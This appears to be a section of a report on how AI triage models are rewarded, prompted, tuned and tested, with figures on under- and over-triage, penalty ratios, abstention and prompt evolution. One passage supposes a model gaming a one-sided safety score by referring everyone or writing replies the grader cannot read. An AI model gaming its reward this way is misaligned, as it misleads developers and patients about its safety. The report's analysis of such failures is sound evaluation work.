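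A reward also can't be more precise than its grader. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, has its grader sort advice into three levels of urgency. The middle level includes "today or tomorrow", "within the next few days" and advice too vague to classify. That may be precise enough for a test, but as a reward it would not train a model to choose "today" over "in a few days", or to be clear about timing at all.

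One-sided safety scores are even easier to satisfy. *IyàwóBench* (2026), which covers fevers in Nigerian primary care, defines its safety score as the share of urgent referrals that a model doesn't downgrade to local treatment. All six models scored 100% on 100 such cases, but a note in the paper suggests that some of these perfect scores included replies in which the scoring program couldn't find a triage decision. As with the symptom checkers' safety scores, a model trained on that score alone could reach 100% by referring everyone, or even by writing replies that the program can't read.

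### Making a missed emergency cost more

A model optimized only for accuracy can miss the rarer, urgent cases. In a small test on invented emergency department complaints, *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) compared a simple word-counting model with two fine-tuned language models. The most accurate model was right 96% of the time but identified only 59% of the urgent cases. The word-counting model was right 81% of the time and identified 87% of them.

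A developer can train a model to treat a missed emergency as worse than a needless emergency visit by giving the two errors different penalties. In the simplest version, a correct decision scores 0, a needless visit scores −1 and a missed emergency scores −R. If a person has a 15% chance of an emergency, advising a visit scores −0.85 on average. With R set to 5, advising home care averages −0.75, so home care scores better. Raising R to 10 lowers that average to −1.5, so the visit scores better, even though the model's medical knowledge is the same.

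The general cut-off is 1/(1 + R), the threshold from the first section. The next table applies it to 1,000 invented users: 600 with a risk of 0.5%, 250 with 4%, 100 with 15% and 50 with 60%. On average, 58 of them have an emergency.

| Penalty ratio R | Risk above which the model sends people | People sent | Emergencies missed | Needless visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 28 | 20 |
| 5 | 17% | 50 | 28 | 20 |
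| 10 | 9% | 150 | 13 | 105 |
| 100 | 1% | 400 | 3 | 345 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 | 942 |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 5 changes nothing here, because nobody's risk lies between the two cut-offs. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 catches three more emergencies but adds 597 needless visits.

The mix of training cases also changes the effective ratio. Suppose a fifth of the training cases are emergencies, but only 0.5% of real uploads are. A model trained with a ratio of 10 learns to send people whose risk is above 9% in the training mix. In real use, the same signs correspond to a risk of only about 0.2%, so the model acts as if the ratio were about 500. Developers often raise the share of emergencies in training sets because there would otherwise be too few to learn from. They then need to adjust the probabilities or the cut-off for the real base rate.

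The best evidence on how models weigh the harm of missed emergencies against that of unnecessary emergency visits comes from prompting. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused the Mount Sinai vignettes, asking each model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do. They compared the answers to estimate the ratio of harms each model seemed to apply. They then stated ratios from 1:100 to 100:1 in plain language and checked whether the advice changed.

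The models' probabilities ranked a random emergency above a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. Their default advice differed much more. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies with a false alarm rate of about 10%, while the other models caught 94% to 100% with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. With a prompt in which a missed emergency counted as five or ten times as serious as a needless visit, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from its implicit priorities rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

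That conclusion is plausible but rests on the same four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes as the original 52%. The team also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which had caught fewer emergencies than could have been caught using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same false alarm rate. On a wider set that counted borderline cases as emergencies, the ranking figures fell to between 88% and 94%.

Models also differed in how closely they followed the stated ratios. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini barely adjusted to the ratios when its reasoning was turned down. A company can't assume that writing "100 times worse" in a prompt will produce a threshold of 1%.

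Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, and the formula works only if a predicted 9% matches a real risk of 9%. Yamin and colleagues suggest collecting some cases that local clinicians have reviewed, then choosing the cut-off whose errors would do the least total harm in those cases. If a model gives a probability of 30% for people whose real risk is 9%, the cut-off can be set at 30%. A hospital can change a cut-off or reword a prompt in minutes, but a ratio built into the training reward is much harder to change. Yamin and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results don't show whether an unequal reward would work as well.

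### Probabilities and permission to abstain

Some newer models, called decision models, return a probability for each option. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) describes the best known of these, Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. A developer defines a question and its possible answers, such as "emergency" and "not an emergency", and Jev assigns a probability to each answer without writing any text. According to You and colleagues, TypeSafe trained Jev with a method that rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct decisions.

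In November, Bontrup tested 16 decision models on 233 synthetic and 10,000 real cases (*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, 2026). The best results were 72.1% correct on the synthetic cases and, on the real ones, 56.1% agreement with an existing triage algorithm, which may itself be wrong. Neither result is good enough to justify replacing a triage engine, and Bontrup doesn't recommend doing so.

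The models did better at recognising emergencies early, using only a person's demographics, main complaints, risk factors and answers to red-flag questions. The best model reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.87, meaning it would score a random emergency higher than a random non-emergency 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model with a high AUROC can still make many errors, because AUROC measures how well the model ranks cases and doesn't show where to set the threshold for an alert. If the scores for emergencies and non-emergencies follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.87 that is set to catch 95% of emergencies will also flag about 52% of non-emergencies. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, 2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.874 across four emergency department studies,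 but Ashour warns that this doesn't show the models are better than usual triage at the thresholds clinicians would use. The review projects that, per 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms.

A model that can abstain makes fewer errors because it decides only the clearer cases. Bontrup found that with a 5% error margin, the best model could decide for or against an emergency for about half of users. The bell-curve example gives a similar share if 300 of 10,000 users have an emergency and the developer sets a high cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of non-emergencies and a low one that wrongly rules out 5% of emergencies.

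| Early decision | Emergencies (of 300) | Non-emergencies (of 9,700) |
|---|---|---|
| Send to the emergency department | 144 | 485 |
| Rule out an emergency | 15 | 4,649 |
| Abstain and keep asking | 141 | 4,566 |

With two cut-offs, the model misses 15 emergencies and sends 485 people to hospital needlessly. A single cut-off that missed the same number of emergencies would send about 5,050 people needlessly. With two cut-offs, however, the undecided group must answer more questions, which may lead to more errors later. Nearly half of the people with an emergency get an answer without a long questionnaire. Among those ruled out, about 1 in 310 has an emergency, which is below the 1% threshold.

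The 5% margin has to apply to each group separately. Otherwise, software could rule out an emergency for every user in this example and stay within the margin, because only 3% of them have an emergency.

A model that abstains also needs somewhere to send the cases it leaves undecided. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) suggests clinicians or slower models. A symptom checker can ask its remaining questions. A chatbot that only said "I'm not sure" at eleven at night would leave the user still unsure how urgent the problem is.

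*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) tested current models on 15 medical datasets and found that most had trouble both noticing when no listed answer was correct and using an option to abstain. Jev was also weaker on tasks that depended mainly on numbers, which is a serious drawback for interpreting glucose logs and watch data.

You et al. found that how often Jev asked for more information depended heavily on how the question was worded. When "ask for more information" was one of four actions, Jev chose it at 3 of the 37 points that called for it. When asked separately whether the information was sufficient, Jev judged it insufficient at 36 of those 37 points, but also at 54 of the other 98. An assistant built on the first question would rarely ask for more information, and one built on the second would question more than half of the people who had already given enough.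 In a follow-up, rephrasing the separate question changed between 11% and 13% of the decisions.

### Searching for a better prompt or program

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and search for better instructions. Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*. They started with a set of short programs that asked a language model questions and turned its answers into a triage level. A second copy of the model rewrote the programs, and a scoring formula rated each new version. The system archived programs that scored well in different ways and then rewrote those, for up to 600 rounds.

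For the 45 vignettes from the 2015 symptom checker audit, the formula was:

score = 0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × share of emergencies caught

The extra term gives emergencies only slightly more weight. Fifteen of the 45 vignettes are emergencies, so catching one more raises the score by about 0.029, while getting one more self-care case right raises it by about 0.019. A missed emergency therefore counts about 1.5 times as much as any other error. The system also rejected programs that were less than 50% accurate, which excluded any that called every case an emergency.

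The best starting program classified 77% of the vignettes correctly and identified 60% of the emergencies. The best evolved program classified 87% correctly and identified 97% of the emergencies, but accuracy on self-care cases fell from 84% to 81%. The evolved program used a fairly simple prompt that set different boundaries between urgency levels, without the triage manuals that some starting programs used.

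The main weakness is overfitting, or learning the quirks of the test cases. The team tried thousands of versions and chose the best one using the same 45 vignettes on which it reported the result. On 48 vignettes by other authors, the program still caught every emergency, but its accuracy fell to 75% because it over-triaged many non-emergencies. The triage prompt that reached 90% in the ChatGPT Health replication came with a similar warning, since it helped some models and made others worse.

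A second experiment used separate cases for training and testing. The cases came from records of real emergency department visits, which nurses had rated on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The table shows results on 2,000 test cases for the highest-scoring starting program and two evolved ones. The over-triage figures are calculated from the other two shares.

| Program | Exactly right | Under-triaged | Severely under-triaged | Over-triaged | Level 1 patients recognised |
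|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best starting program | 54% | 29% | 3.6% | 17% | 30% |
| Evolved, highest score | 62% | 22% | 1.2% | 16% | 53% |
| Evolved, more cautious | 54% | 16% | 2.7% | 31% | 80% |

The highest-scoring program beat the starting one on every reported measure but still missed nearly half of the most urgent patients. The cautious program recognised 80% of them but over-triaged almost twice as many cases. Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The search can't determine that, because the developer has already weighted the errors in the scoring formula. The test set also contained very few mild cases, so it provides little evidence about needless visits by people with minor problems.

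One of the cautious program's rules treated a missing blood pressure as zero, which looks like a patient in collapse. Hospital records hid the fault because most include a blood pressure reading. When Sviridov and colleagues tried the program on written vignettes, which often lack one, it labelled every case an emergency. They could find the cause because the rule was in readable code. Personal health data have many such gaps, so a program like this could send a healthy person to hospital because they don't own a blood pressure cuff.

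### A few examples, two opinions or a ranked list

Few-shot prompting, which means putting some solved cases in the prompt, takes far fewer resources than training a model. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with six models and 300 questions that people had sent to an online doctor service. For each question, the models chose between self-care, a routine visit, clinician review within 24 to 48 hours and emergency care.

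With 12 examples in the prompt, the average macro-F1 score rose from 35 to 41 out of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, from 37 to 48. With only four examples, four of the six models did slightly worse than with none, though these differences could be due to chance. Zhou and Li picked clear-cut examples, which may not help with borderline cases. The reference labels are also uncertain, because a language model drafted them and two researchers who were not clinicians corrected them, changing 38%.

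The study also tested a simple abstention rule that accepts an answer if two models agree and sends the case to a person if they don't. Depending on the pair, 32% to 43% of cases went to a person, and the agreed answers were right only 54% to 60% of the time. Agreement on self-care was fairly reliable, but when two models agreed that someone needed review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Two models can share the same bias, so a second opinion from another chatbot is weak evidence when timing is hardest to judge.

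Ranking messages by urgency avoids the need to assign each one a level. Zhou and Li cite a 2026 study by Gatto and colleagues that compares patient messages in pairs to judge urgency. A model, or a clinician labelling training data, decides which message in each pair is more urgent. Software then gives the messages the scores that best fit all the comparisons, usually by assuming that the bigger the gap between two scores, the more likely the higher-scoring message is to be judged more urgent. The labels may be more consistent because people often find "Which of these is worse?" easier to answer than "Is this a 2 or a 3?"

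Ranking messages by urgency suits a nurse with 100 unread messages, who can start at the top of the list, but it suits a consumer assistant less well because someone asking about their own chest pain isn't in a queue. A ranking also shows only relative urgency, so the top message may be a rash on a quiet day, and a stroke may rank tenth on a bad one. A developer could add reference cases whose urgency level doctors have agreed on, then see where a new message falls among them. The developer would then have to set thresholds again, and decide how much harm each kind of error does.

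### How to test a tuned model

Tuning can improve a total score while making one kind of error more common, so developers should report under-triage and over-triage at each level of urgency. They should also keep the test cases out of the search, as Sviridov and colleagues did with the hospital records. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for patient-facing emergency tools that covers more than whether the urgency level was right.

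Severe misses should be counted separately, but the count depends on how "severe" is defined. Zhou and Li call under-triage severe if the answer is at least two levels too low. The four leading models made no such errors on 26 emergencies, though with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as 11%. The models did miss between 9 and 15 of the 26. Each of those answers was only one level too low, so it must have advised review within 24 to 48 hours, the same advice ChatGPT Health gave the asthma patient. A safer definition would count a miss as severe if the delay could cause death or lasting harm, however many levels too low the answer is.

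Results on written cases may not carry over to real patients. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on records of 16,107 consecutive adults who walked into a German emergency department. Agreement with the nurses' ESI levels ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Only a prompt that took the model through the triage steps in order reached the top of that range, and prompt structure seemed to matter more than the model's size or design. Agreement was never above 0.30 on whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or an urgent care practice, which is closer to the choice a person at home faces.

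Most of the models were also overconfident. Their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, ranged from 0.10 to 0.36. A model that gave 90% confidence and was right 55% of the time would have an error of 0.35. A low error isn't enough by itself, because in the test by You and colleagues, a baseline that used no information about the patient had an error of 0.009, far lower than any of the models.

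For triage, calibration matters most near the cut-off, and checking it there takes a lot of data. If a model correctly estimates a 1% risk of an emergency for each of 1,000 people, the number of emergencies could still range from about 4 to 17 by chance.

Nurses' ratings are also an imperfect standard. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 US emergency departments, which compared each patient's ESI level with the care they turned out to need. Nurses rated patients as too urgent in 28.9% of visits and not urgent enough in 3.3%. They under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than white patients. A model trained to match such ratings could learn the same bias, and it would score better for doing so if tested against the same ratings. What happened to the patient is a better standard where records exist.

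Paired cases can show whether a model uses a measurement correctly. The two cases differ in only one value, and the tester decides in advance whether that difference should change the advice.

| What differs within the pair | What the advice should do |
|---|---|
| Ketones of 0.3 or 3.2 mmol/L in someone with type 1 diabetes who has just vomited and has a glucose of 160 mg/dL | Become emergency care at 3.2 |
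| A temperature of 37.0°C or 38.3°C in a ten-day-old baby who seems well | Become emergency care at 38.3°C |
| A normal potassium result, present or absent, in someone with signs of ketoacidosis | Stay the same |
| A normal blood pressure, present or absent, in someone with a cold | Stay the same |

A pair should count as correct only if both answers are right. A model that sends everyone to hospital would then fail the first two pairs, as would one that ignores the numbers. The last pair would have exposed the program that read a missing blood pressure as zero. Testers should run each case several times, because Benning and colleagues found that answers varied substantially between repeats in 23% of cases. With one run, a random change could look like a response to the measurement.
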